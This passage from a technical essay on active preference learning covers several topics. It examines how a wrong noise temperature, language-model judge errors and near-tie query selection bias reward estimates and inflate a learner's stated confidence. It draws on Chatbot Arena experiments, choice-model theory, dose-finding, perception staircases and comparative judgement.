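Du and colleagues tested several selection rules with 17 language-model judges on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' responses. Each run added between 32 and 512 human answers and between 256 and 1,024 judge answers to a common starting estimate, and the rules differed only in which pairs went to the judge. Regret measures the loss from acting on the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to separate human votes.

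| How the learner chose pairs for the judge | Regret (× 1,000) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new answers | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| New human answers only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Most uncertain prediction | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Most information about the reward (D-optimal) | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Information weighted by effect on later choices | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| The same, adjusted for judge errors | 1.99 | 58.3% |

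Asking about the pairs with the most uncertain predictions produced 2.75 times the regret of random selection and left the learner with a worse estimate than it started with. The cause may be mostly noise rather than amplification. Every selection rule used the same final fit, which already allowed for judge errors. Like maximum entropy sampling, this rule can also favour pairs that reveal little. Adding only human answers also raised the regret, even though the new data then contained no judge errors.

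The D-optimal rule, which is related to information gain and takes the feature differences into account, had half the regret of random selection even though it ignored judge errors when choosing pairs. The Arena results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing pairs because their predicted split is close to even than against choosing them for the information they provide.

Du and colleagues propose the last rule in the table. It takes the information a comparison seems to carry about human preferences and subtracts the part that a judge error could explain equally well. This adjustment reduced regret by 29% compared with the same rule without it, and improved results in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. The gain shrank as the number of judge answers grew, and the D-optimal rule did about as well when both kinds of answer were plentiful. The adjustment also needs good data on the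 judge's past errors. In a simulation with little such data, it did worse than the unadjusted rule.

Leaving the judge's errors out of the final fit did far more harm. In another simulation, people were indifferent between the options in every pair, but the judge picked the first option 60% of the time. A learner that ignored this bias had about 39 times the loss of one that modelled it correctly, even though the learner's own calculation, which assumed no bias, predicted that it would have the smaller loss.

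### When a wrong curve still gives the right direction

Economists and statisticians have known since the 1980s that assuming the wrong choice curve can be harmless. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) gave conditions for models of choice among several options, and *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) proved a general version. Under these conditions, the learned weights converge to a multiple of the true ones, so their direction (the balance between features) is right even if their size is wrong.

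Applied to comparisons, the result has three main conditions:

- The person's choice probability depends on the features only through the reward difference Δ = w·x.
- The learner minimises a convex loss that has a proper minimum. The logistic loss is convex.
- For any other weights v, the average of v·x among questions with the same Δ is a linear function of Δ. This holds if the feature differences have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve in several dimensions.

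The person's choice frequencies are the same for all questions with the same Δ, though the predictions from any candidate weights v may vary among them. Because the loss is convex, replacing v·x with its average over those questions cannot increase the expected loss. By the third condition, that average is a multiple of Δ (plus a constant, which is zero if the learner randomises the order of the options). Some multiple of the true weights therefore fits at least as well as v. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) includes a related proof that, for a strictly increasing curve, the link between answers and features points the same way as the true weights, not the opposite way.

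The result does not apply if the car's weights must add up to one, because it requires a fit in which their overall size can vary freely. It also does not apply to a passenger who judges speed more reliably than distance, because that passenger's choices depend on more than Δ. Ruud acknowledged that the assumption behind his result was too restrictive for general use. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, warns that wrong choice models usually give inconsistent estimates. Robust standard errors, a common correction for the stated uncertainty, are then of little use because they describe the spread around the wrong value.

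### Whether near-tie selection breaks the condition

The learner does not know the true reward difference Δ, so it selects pairs using its estimate, and the effect on the learned reward depends on how it selects. Selecting on Δ itself would be safe. For example, keeping only pairs with Δ between −0.5 and 0.5 would not change the mix of features at each remaining value of Δ.

Suppose the available feature differences follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, and the learner keeps each pair with a probability that falls as a Gaussian function of the size of the estimated reward difference. The feature differences of the selected pairs are then also Gaussian, so the third condition holds even if the reward estimate is wrong. The condition may not hold if the learner instead repeatedly takes the highest-scoring pair from a limited pool.

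Suppose the car's hurried passenger, with weights of 2/3 on speed and 1/3 on distance, flips a coin when the reward difference is smaller than 0.5 and otherwise follows the logistic rule with β = 2. The car's model uses the plain logistic rule but allows weights of any size. With only two kinds of question, it can fit the choice frequency for each exactly.

First, the car asks about x = (3, −3) and x = (1, −5), whose true differences are 1 and −1. The log-odds of the passenger's choices are 2 and −2, and the weights that reproduce them are 4/3 and 2/3, which have the correct balance of 2 to 1. Any other curve that treats the two sides alike and favours the better option would give the same balance.

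If the car's current estimate puts only 55% of the weight on speed, the pairs x = (3, −3) and x = (2, −3) look like near ties, with estimated differences of 0.30 and −0.25. Their true differences are 1 and 1/3, both positive. The passenger flips a coin for the second pair, so the log-odds are 2 and 0, and the fitted weights are 2 and 4/3. This puts 60% of the weight on speed instead of the true 67%. The car now predicts an even split for the second pair, and repeating the question produces one. Doubling that pair's differences to (4, −6) would raise the true difference to 2/3, above the threshold, and expose the error. Information gain favors large trade-offs, so it can help here if the pool contains them.

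Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, prove that a learner that fits a straight line by least squares gets the direction nearly right if the departure from the third condition is small compared with R², the share of the variation in the answers that the line explains. Near-tie selection weakens this guarantee by reducing R². For a person with β = 2, R² is about 62% when reward differences are spread evenly from −3 to 3, but only about 1% when they run from −0.2 to 0.2.

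### Learning the curve as well

A learner can avoid choosing a curve in advance. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a method that learns an increasing curve along with the items' scores. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) trains language models without specifying the curve. He proves that some versions of the method converge to the best policy if choices depend only on the reward difference and the data cover the responses that matter. Near-tie questions are poorly suited to learning the curve because they reveal only its middle.

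A learner that fits a flexible curve must also assume that choices split evenly at a true tie. Otherwise, in the exchange-rate example, it could slide the whole curve sideways and change θ to match. This assumption lets the learner recover the correct rate of 3 from evenly spread questions for the person who distrusts generous offers. But for the person who habitually picks A in close decisions, it moves the estimate from 2.8 to 2.5, the same wrong answer that the near-tie learner reached with a fixed curve.

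## How a wrong temperature makes the learner too certain

A habit of picking one option in close decisions moves the point at which a person's choices split evenly, but many errors in a noise model do not. A logistic curve passes through one half at a tie whatever its temperature, as does any other curve that treats the two options alike. A learner that keeps asking at its estimated tie could therefore find the true tie even with the wrong β. This is a serious objection to the claim that near-tie questions amplify errors, and it is largely correct for a learner with one unknown tie point, but that learner can still badly misjudge how accurate its estimate is.

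### Finding the tie with the wrong curve

In the exchange-rate example, a learner offers m units of good A against one unit of good B. The true rate is 3. Suppose the person has no habits and picks A with probability σ(2(m − 3)), so the true coefficient, β*, is 2. The learner assumes β = 3.

If the learner's current estimate is 3.5, it offers 3.5 units of A and predicts an even split. The person picks A 73% of the time, so the learner lowers its estimate. The estimate would fall with any positive β, and it stops drifting only at the true rate of 3, where the split is even.

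With other questions, a wrong β can bias the estimate in a way that even unlimited answers would not correct. Suppose the learner asks only about generous offers, spread evenly from m = 3 to m = 6. The person picks A in 88.5% of them, but a learner with β = 3 and the correct exchange rate would predict 92.3%. The learner fits the lower rate by raising its estimate of the exchange rate to 3.20. Asking at the estimated tie removes this error.

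Statisticians have studied this kind of search since 1951, when Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a method for finding where a noisy response reaches a target level. *Efficient Model-Based Sequential Designs for Sensitivity Experiments* (Wu, 1983) proposed fitting a logistic curve to all the answers so far and testing next where that curve reaches the target. Wu ran two simulations with the same ten starting measurements and the same true slope at the midpoint. After 35 measurements, one version of his method had a root mean squared error of 0.42 when the true curve was logistic and 0.34 when it came from a bell-curve model, so assuming the wrong shape did no visible harm. His learner also estimated the steepness, so these simulations did not test a fixed wrong β.

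Ying and Wu (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Sequential Designs Based on Maximum Likelihood Recursions*, proved that such searches converge for the logistic model and several others. With a simple limit on extreme moves, they converge even when the model is wrong. According to Freise (2016), in *On Convergence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Adaptive Designs*, Ying and Wu's main proof places each question at the current estimate and assumes that any separate estimate of the steepness converges to its true value. A learner with a fixed wrong β violates the second assumption, so it has to rely on the result for wrong models.

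The learner must also be able to query at any value it chooses. Suppose the true exchange rate is 3.3 but every offer must be a whole number. Only a learner with the correct β then reaches 3.3. A learner with β = 3 keeps asking at m = 3, where the person picks A 35% of the time. It infers a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.3 from this frequency and settles at 3.2. A learner with β = 1 infers a gap of 0.6 from the same frequency, which makes m = 4 look like the closer tie. Answers at 4 push its estimate back down, and it settles at 3.5, where it switches between the two questions.

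Clinical trials that look for the dose causing side effects in a chosen share of patients face a similar obstacle, because drugs come in a few fixed doses. Cheung's *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) shows that a Robbins–Monro search that rounds each estimate to the nearest dose can get stuck, because its steps eventually become too small to change the rounded dose. A common model-based method can find the right dose even when its model is wrong, but only in some cases. A preference learner with a small pool of pairs is likewise less protected against a wrong β than one that can construct any trade-off.

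### How far one answer moves the estimate

A wrong β makes the learner's corrections the wrong size. Here θ is the estimated exchange rate, and Y is 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise.

1. The best-fitting θ makes the predicted number of A choices equal the actual number. At a new question with m = θ, the learner predicts one half, so the answer differs from the prediction by Y − ½.
2. Near a tie, the assumed curve has slope β/4. If most of the n questions so far were near the current estimate, raising θ by one unit lowers the predicted number of A choices by about nβ/4. To restore the match, the learner changes θ by −(4/(βn))(Y − ½).
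3. Let e be the current error, θ − 3. The person actually picks A with probability of about ½ + β*e/4. On average, the answer therefore removes a fraction β*/(βn) of the error.
4. A choice near a tie has variance ¼. Multiplied by the square of 4/(βn), this adds 4/(β²n²) to the variance of the estimate.
5. If V is the variance before the answer, the variance afterwards is about (1 − 2β*/(βn))V + 4/(β²n²).
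6. Try V = c/n, which falls by about c/n² with each answer. Then c = 2β*c/β − 4/β², so c = 4/(β(2β* − β)).

The actual variance is therefore

4 / (β(2β* − β)n)

The learner calculates something else. It credits each answer at a tie with β²/4 of information, so it claims a variance of

4 / (β²n)

The two agree only when β = β*. Otherwise the actual variance is β/(2β* − β) times the claimed one.

Work on the Robbins–Monro method gives the same result. Cheung gives the limiting variance as s²/(b(2M′ − b)n) when b < 2M′, where b sets the step size, M′ is the true slope at the target and s² is the variance of one answer. Substituting b = β/4, M′ = β*/4 and s² = ¼ yields the formula above. He gives the equivalent formula for a learner that, like this one, repeatedly fits a logistic curve with a fixed slope. *Asymptotic properties of adaptive designs through differentiability in quadratic mean*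 (2023) traces the underlying theory to work in the 1950s and stresses that it does not depend on a model of the response.

That independence means the person's choices need not follow a logistic curve. The curve must be smooth and rise through one half at the tie, and β* is four times its slope there. The calculation also assumes one unknown tie point, a learner that never updates β, independent noise in each answer, and many answers.

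Even a small departure from the logistic rule can make the learner too certain. Suppose the learner assumes β = 2, which is correct except that the person answers at random 10% of the time. The slope at the tie falls by 10%, so β* is 1.8 and the actual variance is 1.25 times the claimed one. If difficult trade-offs instead lower the person's β from 2 to 1.4, the actual variance is 2.5 times the claimed one. The formula does not cover a person who answers at random throughout a band around the tie, because the slope there is zero and the search has no single point to find.

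### Claimed and actual uncertainty

The table shows the effect of different assumptions about a person whose true coefficient is 2. Dividing either variance by the number of answers gives its approximate value in a long questionnaire. The last column shows how often the learner's 95% interval would contain the true exchange rate.

| Assumed β | Claimed variance × n | Actual variance × n | Actual ÷ claimed | True coverage of a 95% interval |
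|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.00 | 2.29 | 0.14 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 3 | 74% |
| 3.5 | 0.33 | 2.29 | 7 | 54% |

A learner that assumes β = 3 has an actual variance only a third above the best possible, but three times its own estimate. A learner that assumes β = 1 has exactly the same actual variance, but its estimate is nine times the first learner's.

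This matters most for a learner that decides when to stop. Suppose it stops when it calculates a standard error of 0.1. If it assumes β = 3, it underestimates the noise and stops after about 44 answers, when the actual standard error is about 0.17, so its estimate is less reliable than it appears. Reaching 0.1 would take about 133 answers. If it assumes β = 1, it overestimates the noise and wastes the person's time by asking 400 questions, ending with a standard error of about 0.06.

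A wrong β also distorts the learner's estimate of its own precision when the questions are not adaptive. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 6, a learner with β = 3 calculates a variance of about 2.0/n, but the actual variance is about 3.0/n.

| Questions, with β = 3 and β* = 2 | Claimed variance × n | Actual variance × n | Actual ÷ claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the current estimate | 0.44 | 1.33 | 3 |
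| Evenly from 0 to 6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The near-tie learner is still more than twice as precise as the learner that asks evenly spread questions, so adaptive questioning does not increase the total error here. But it doubles the factor by which the learner understates its variance. Its advantage also shrinks, because the wrong β raises the near-tie learner's variance by a third and barely changes the other learner's.

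### When β is more than twice too high

The formula stops holding when β reaches 2β*. The nth answer removes a fraction β*/(βn) of the current error, so an early error shrinks roughly as n^(−β*/β). With the correct β, it shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n at which random error falls, so a bad start soon stops mattering. At β = 2β*, both shrink at about the same rate, and at higher β the early error dominates. If β is four times too high, the early error shrinks as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many answers instead of the usual four.

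The car that assumes β = 2 for a passenger whose β is 1 is exactly at this limit. Suppose it starts from the correct weights and always has a pair available that ties at its current estimate. By the same approximation, its actual variance would be between five and six times the claimed variance after 100 answers and about ten times after 10,000. This ratio grows even though the car's estimate becomes more accurate with more answers.

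According to *The Proximal Robbins-Monro Method* (2015), these searches can be arbitrarily slow if the step sizes are even slightly wrong. A search for a single tie point tolerates more error, and its estimate converges more slowly than 1/√n only if β is at least twice the true value. The paper also notes that steps that are too large can make other versions of the method diverge within a few iterations. Here, a β far below the true value would make the steps too large, and the early ones could move the estimate far off.

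Near-tie questions provide little information about β, which makes it hard to fix the problem by estimating β as well. Cheung notes that replacing the fixed step constant with an estimate of the true slope gives the lowest variance in theory, but that the resulting instability may cancel the gain in small or moderate samples. Wu found similar instability in simulations, where his adaptive version of the Robbins–Monro method needed a limit on its step size to perform stably. When that limit was very loose, the method's error sometimes rose as measurements accumulated.

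### Short questionnaires

The variance formula describes long searches, and Wu found that short ones can behave differently. For a true curve with β* = 1, the formula gives 4 as the best step constant. In one simulation, a plain Robbins–Monro search with that constant had a root mean squared error of 1.19 after 35 measurements. Constants of 16 and 32, which correspond to assuming a β of 1/4 and 1/8, reduced the error to 0.73 and 0.74. The first ten measurements often gave a poor starting estimate, and the steps with a constant of 4 were too small to correct it.

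Repeatedly fitting the whole logistic curve worked better still, with an error of about 0.36, close to the 0.34 that the formula gives for 35 answers with the correct β. The plain search keeps only its latest position, while the curve fit uses all the earlier answers and can move far when they warrant it. Across his simulations, Wu estimated that his method needed 25% to 60% fewer measurements than the best adaptive Robbins–Monro search. He called large-sample theory "quite irrelevant" at these sizes, so its exact ratios are a poor guide to a questionnaire of 15 or 20 questions.

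### Wrong slopes in perception experiments

Perception researchers have directly tested the effect of assuming a wrong slope for the response curve. In an adaptive staircase, a computer makes a stimulus fainter or stronger after each answer to find a person's threshold. Researchers usually fix the slope in advance because estimating it takes many more trials.

Alcalá Quintana and García Pérez (2004), in *The role of parametric assumptions in adaptive Bayesian estimation*, simulated several versions of this procedure. Staircases worked best when the assumed curve was symmetric and flatter than the true one. Their estimates became unbiased within ten trials, with a standard error of 0.617 divided by the square root of the number of trials. This supports the idea that assuming too much noise is safer than assuming too little.

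In *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) studied how well people detect depth from small differences between the images in their two eyes. They tested 260 adults and children in three experiments and fitted a logistic curve to each person's answers. The width of these curves ranged from 0.03 to 3.5 on a logarithmic scale, so no single assumed slope could suit everyone.

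The researchers then simulated these people with 19 different assumed widths, running 2,000 staircases of 30 trials for each person and width. Assuming too steep a curve generally made the results more biased and more variable than assuming too flat a curve, though a curve that was far too flat also did harm. In the task with two possible answers, the best assumed width was 1.7, while the average person's width was 1.0. A width of 1.7 gives a slope about 40% lower than a width of 1.0.

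A staircase with this deliberately flat curve also did well against five other Bayesian procedures, including some that estimated the slope or averaged over possible slopes. It generally had the lowest bias and the least variable results, particularly with few trials. A designer of a short preference questionnaire might likewise do better to fix β at a cautious value than to try to learn it for each person.

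These staircases looked for the point where people are right 75% of the time, because guessing alone gives 50% in a task with two answers. A wrong slope can move that point, so the bias that Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues found does not carry over to preference ties, but the greater variability does. It fits the variance formula, in which halving β raises the variance by a third and doubling β stops the estimate from converging at the usual rate. Most of the earlier studies they review also favour a flatter curve. The exception simulated people who lapsed 20% of the time and found that one procedure did better with a curve that was too steep and another with one that was too flat.

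### Early mistakes in adaptive tests

Computerised adaptive tests search for a person's ability in the same way. They choose each question with a difficulty close to the current ability estimate, so the test taker has about an even chance of answering correctly. Under the Rasch model, a logistic model that gives every question the same slope, the estimate converges to the true value. When slopes differ between questions, always choosing the most informative question can prevent convergence unless the designer modifies the selection rule.

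A common worry is that a capable student who makes a careless mistake early on never recovers. By the derivation above, such a mistake on the fifth answer shifts the estimate by 4/(5β), and later answers shrink the shift in proportion to n^(−β*/β). The table uses a person with β* = 2.

| Assumed β | Shift just after the fifth answer | Shift remaining after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.002 |
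| 2 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.046 |

A learner that assumes precise answers shifts its estimate less after the mistake, because under that assumption only small corrections should be needed, but it also takes longer to recover. With β = 4, the shift that remains after 100 answers is more than twice as large as with the correct β, and nearly as large as the standard error of 0.05 that the learner computes. With β = 1, the estimate shifts too far at first, but the effect of the mistake then almost disappears. In a test of ten questions, however, that initial shift might matter more than the slow recovery with β = 4.

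### Inflated reliability in comparative judgement

Schools sometimes grade essays by comparative judgement, in which judges see two essays at a time and choose the better one. The organisers then fit the Bradley–Terry model to these choices to place all the essays on one scale. An adaptive version pairs essays whose current scores are close. The assessment researcher Tom Bramley has warned that this pairing produces biased statistics and artificially inflates the reliability of the scores, as reported in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026).

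The usual measure, scale separation reliability, is the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = (observed variance − error variance) / observed variance

The organisers take the error variance from the fitted model, so their reliability measure rises if the model underestimates that variance. Suppose people's true exchange rates have a variance of 0.04, and each person answers 100 near-tie questions. If the learner assumes β = 3 and the true value is β* = 2, the errors add 0.0133 to the observed variance, but the calculation subtracts only 0.0044. This gives a reliability of 0.92 instead of the correct 0.75.

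Adaptive pairing can cause the inflation even when the noise model is correct. A uniformly wrong β can't cause it by itself, because comparative judgement leaves the scale of the scores free. In a simple example of adaptive pairing, judges compare four equally good essays by rating how much better one is than the other, with a normally distributed error of variance 1. In the first round, they compare A with B and C with D. In the second, they compare the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. A least-squares fit then gives each essay a score.

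If the second round had ignored the first-round results, the squared scores would add up to 1.25 on average. This equals the fit's estimate for noise alone, so the reliability would be zero. Pairing winners with winners raises the average to 1.49, but the noise estimate stays at 1.25, which gives a reliability of about 0.16 for differences that do not exist. Both winners are ahead only by luck, and a match between them cannot show that winners as a group are no better than losers. This effect is related to the winner's curse in market research, and it can add to any overconfidence from a wrong noise model.

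Later studies generally support the reliability measure. Jayasinghe and colleagues describe an analysis of 26 assessments that split the judges into halves and found that the measure closely predicted how well the two halves agreed. A second analysis, of 101 data sets, also found it a good guide to agreement between judges and suggested that about ten comparisons per essay are usually enough. But Bramley's warning was about adaptive pairing, and the measure could still fail there even if it is accurate for most assessments.

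Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a replacement that compares the spread of the essays' average posterior scores with the posterior uncertainty about the scores. In their simulations, this measure rose with the accuracy of the ranking. It depends on the model for that uncertainty, so it can't be used to check the noise model independently. They also prove that a Bayesian learner converges under adaptive pairing if it occasionally picks a pair at random, but this result concerns the eventual ranking more than the precision claimed after a few comparisons.

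Their robustness test fits the idea that symmetric noise leaves ties in place. At a moderate noise level, replacing 30% of the judgements with random choices had little effect on the ranking. Random choices flatten the response curve but keep its midpoint at one half, so the order of the essays can stay the same even though the evidence for it is weaker. Choosing pairs by the entropy of the predicted outcome was the best rule at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, it ranked the essays less accurately than a rule that chose pairs to separate their scores relative to the remaining uncertainty.

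## How a wrong noise model distorts the choice of later queries

An acquisition score depends on how reliable the person's answers are assumed to be. A wrong β can therefore change both which query the learner selects next and how it interprets the answer.

### Overstated scores

Suppose two equally likely rewards imply reward differences of +2 and −2 for the same question, double the differences between trips A and B in the car example. With β = 1, the question's information gain is 0.473 bits. If the passenger's β is really 0.5, the answer is less reliable and the information gain is only 0.160 bits.

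Even 0.160 bits is too generous, because it assumes that the learner reads the answer with the correct β. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, define a measure for a learner that reads its data with the wrong model. Here it equals the average change in the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward:

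P log₂(2Q) + (1 − P) log₂(2(1 − Q))

P is how often the passenger picks the better option, and Q is how often the learner expects the passenger to do so. With P = 0.731 and Q = 0.881, the result is 0.041 bits, less than a tenth of the score that led the learner to ask the question.

| Reward difference under the two rewards | Score at the assumed β = 1 | Worth if read with the true β = 0.5 | Worth if read with β = 1 |
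|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.160 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| ±1.5 | 0.315 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| ±2 | 0.473 | 0.160 | 0.041 |
| ±4 | 0.870 | 0.473 | 0.286 |

The overstatement is worst for close comparisons. If the two rewards imply small differences of ±Δ and the true coefficient is β*, the score is about β²Δ²/8 nats. An answer read correctly is worth β*²Δ²/8, and an answer read with the wrong β is worth

β(2β* − β)Δ²/8

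This falls to zero when β is twice the true value, β*. Above that it is negative, so the average answer moves the learner away from the truth. The factor β(2β* − β) also appears in the variance of a near-tie search, which stops converging at the usual rate when β reaches 2β*.

The questions rank in the same order in all three columns of the table. For symmetric questions like these, the score rises with the size of the difference at every positive β, so using the same wrong β for every question does not change which one the learner picks.

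The wrong β does mislead a rule for when to stop, and can make a learner ask a question that isn't worth asking or stop too soon after repeated answers. Suppose the car can ask only the ±2 question and stops when the score falls below 0.2 bits. With β = 1 it asks the question, but with the correct β it would not. If the limit is instead 0.05 bits and the passenger has given the same answer twice, the car with β = 1 is 98% sure of the reward and scores a third attempt at 0.038 bits, so it stops. With the correct β it would be 88% sure, score the third attempt at 0.069 bits and ask again.

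Catanach and Das also propose a score for how well an experiment could distinguish the assumed model from an alternative. Asking the ±2 question twice helps distinguish the two values of β, because the answers agree 79% of the time if β is 1 and 61% of the time if it is 0.5. A single answer doesn't help, because the learner predicts an even split at either β. Ordinary information gain does not count the value of testing β, because the learner treats β as known.

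### When the noise differs between questions

The ranking itself can be wrong if people answer some questions more reliably than others. Suppose the passenger answers the ±2 question with β = 0.5, perhaps because very different trips are hard to compare. A second question has smaller differences, 22.5 mph and 22.5 metres, which imply ±1.5 under the two rewards. The passenger finds this question easier and answers it with β = 1.

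A car that assumes β = 1 for both questions scores the first at 0.473 bits and the second at 0.315, so it asks the first. The true values are 0.160 and 0.315. If the car asked one question five times and took the majority answer, it would identify the right reward 88% of the time with the first question and 95% with the second.

A smaller difference in noise is enough to reverse the true order, because the second question is better whenever the passenger's β on the first is below 0.75. In the market-research experiments, people answered statistically efficient designs less consistently, which suggests that such differences are realistic and tend to affect the questions a learner scores most highly.

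### A narrower band around the tie

Once the learner's distribution of weights has narrowed, information gain is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the variance of the estimated reward difference Δ. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at a tie and falls to half its peak at βΔ ≈ ±1.76, where the learner expects the better option to win 85% of the time. Among pairs with equal variance, only those with Δ within about 1.76/β of zero therefore score at least half as much as a tie. Raising β from 1 to 2 narrows this range from ±1.76 to ±0.88.

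Doubling the assumed β halves the band. A person whose true β is 1 picks the better option only 71% of the time at the edge of the narrower band, so the questions are harder than the learner's noise model predicts.

The narrower band can change the learner's choice even when the noise is the same for every question. Suppose that, late in the earlier example, the car must ask about either trips E and F, which tie at the mean, or the enlarged version of A and B, which has an expected difference of 2 but four times the variance.

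| Pair | Gain at β = 1 (nats) | Gain at β = 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| A and B with both differences doubled | 0.019 | 0.021 |

If the passenger's β is 1, the second pair is better to ask about. A car that assumes β = 2 asks about E and F instead, expecting almost four times as much information as the answer could provide. If it also uses β = 2 to interpret the answer, it learns almost nothing.

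Underestimating β has the opposite effect. At β = 0.5 the band extends to ±3.53, so the learner accepts easier questions and may ask some whose answers were never in much doubt.

### Separating the two uses of β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested these two uses of β separately in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Their simulated robot learned how a person valued four colours of tile on a 10-by-10 grid. It could ask for a comparison, a demonstration or an emergency stop, in which the person decides when a planned path should end. Each kind of feedback had its own β. Every candidate reward was a vector of length one, so the robot could not make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward.

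They first prove three propositions about reading feedback:

1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards for any assumed β.
2. The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.
3. If the person makes a mistake that costs d units of reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most e^(−βd), so it shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

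The proof of the second proposition covers only a single choice. If a passenger instead answers the ±2 question twice and gives opposite answers, the car's estimate returns to 50% whatever value of β it uses.

When the better option is ahead by 2, raising the assumed β from 1 to 2 cuts the predicted probability of a mistake from 11.9% to 1.8%. When it is ahead by only 0.2, the predicted probability falls from 45% to 40%. A single mistake on an easy question therefore distorts the estimate far more than one near a tie, although mistakes near ties are much more common.

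In simulations with randomly chosen questions, overestimating β made the robot behave worse. Underestimating it made the learned reward values less accurate but did little harm to the robot's behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who lack a good estimate of β to err on the low side.

β could be estimated accurately by giving the simulated person a known reward. With four such rewards and five pieces of feedback on each, the average errors were about 0.05. Estimating β also helped with some simulated people who did not follow the logistic rule. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random, the loss from acting on the learned reward for a person who was both short-sighted and too focused on extreme moments was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with an estimated β. Estimating β did not help with an over-optimistic person.

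The robot then chose its own questions by information gain. The best kind of feedback depended on β, even when all three kinds had the same β. Demonstrations gave more information when the person was precise, and comparisons gave more when the person was noisy. A noisy demonstrator can go wrong in many uninformative ways, whereas a comparison restricts the person to two options the robot has picked.

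To separate the two uses, Ghosal and colleagues ran four versions of the robot, with either the correct β or a default for choosing questions, and either the correct β or the default for reading the answers. The more important use changed with the setting:

| Default β | True β for demonstrations | True β for comparisons | True β for stops | More important use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Choosing questions |
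| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Reading answers |

In the first setting, a robot that chose queries with the correct β asked for comparisons, which were by far the most reliable feedback. Interpreting the answers with the default β underestimated the person's precision, but this did little harm. In the second setting, even a robot that chose queries with the default β mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable feedback there. The harm came from interpreting them as ten times more precise than they were. In a third setting, comparisons were the most reliable feedback and the default overestimated every β. There, β mattered both for choosing queries and for interpreting the answers.

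These experiments do not measure how a wrong β affects a learner that only uses pairwise comparisons, because the robot chose between kinds of feedback. The explanation should still apply to such a learner. An error in the β used to choose questions matters when it changes their ranking, and the β used to interpret answers does the most harm when it is too high.

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating β helps with real people in a study of seven users, aged 21 to 58. Each user gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by advancing the display six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the user pressed nothing. For each reward, they estimated β from the other four and compared the results with those from β = 1.

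The estimate significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which the users answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not independent, and the evidence may be weaker than the p-values suggest. The robot also chose from feedback that users had already given, so nobody answered questions that depended on their earlier replies.

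### Later work on the assumed β

β remains difficult to estimate in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the method of Ghosal and colleagues works only with a known reward to calibrate against. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) says that most Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations still need the designer to set β. Its tests on grids suggested that slightly underestimating β is better than overestimating it, in line with the earlier advice.

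*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that a wrong β in the selection step mattered less. Its method chooses both a conversation and a teacher to judge it. In one simulation, the researchers added a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each β used for selection, and performance stayed stable. These errors were all overestimates, and they may seldom have changed which conversation and teacher ranked first. But in the first setting of Ghosal and colleagues, the default β was ten times too high for demonstrations and ten times too low for comparisons, so it favoured the wrong kind of feedback.

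Merker and colleagues' robot resets each feature's β before every question and uses the new values to compute information gain. This could correct the ranking of questions when noise differs between them, but the result then depends on whether people attend to the features the robot names.

Suppose the car tells a passenger to judge trips A and B on speed alone and sets β to 1 for speed and 0 for distance. It then predicts that a hurried passenger will pick A 88% of the time and a cautious one 73% of the time. A hurried passenger who considers distance anyway also picks A 73% of the time, so the car would infer that this passenger is cautious.

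### Questions and beliefs that support each other

The learner's estimate determines its questions, and the answers determine its next estimate. If this loop settles down, it must do so at a fixed point with two properties:

1. The learned reward is the best-fitting reward for the questions the learner keeps asking.
2. Those questions have the highest acquisition scores, given what the learner believes.

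Economists study the same structure in people who act on a wrong model of the world. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a fixed point at which each action is optimal given the person's beliefs, and those beliefs minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The divergence weights each action by how often the person takes it, just as the fit of a reward depends on the query distribution.

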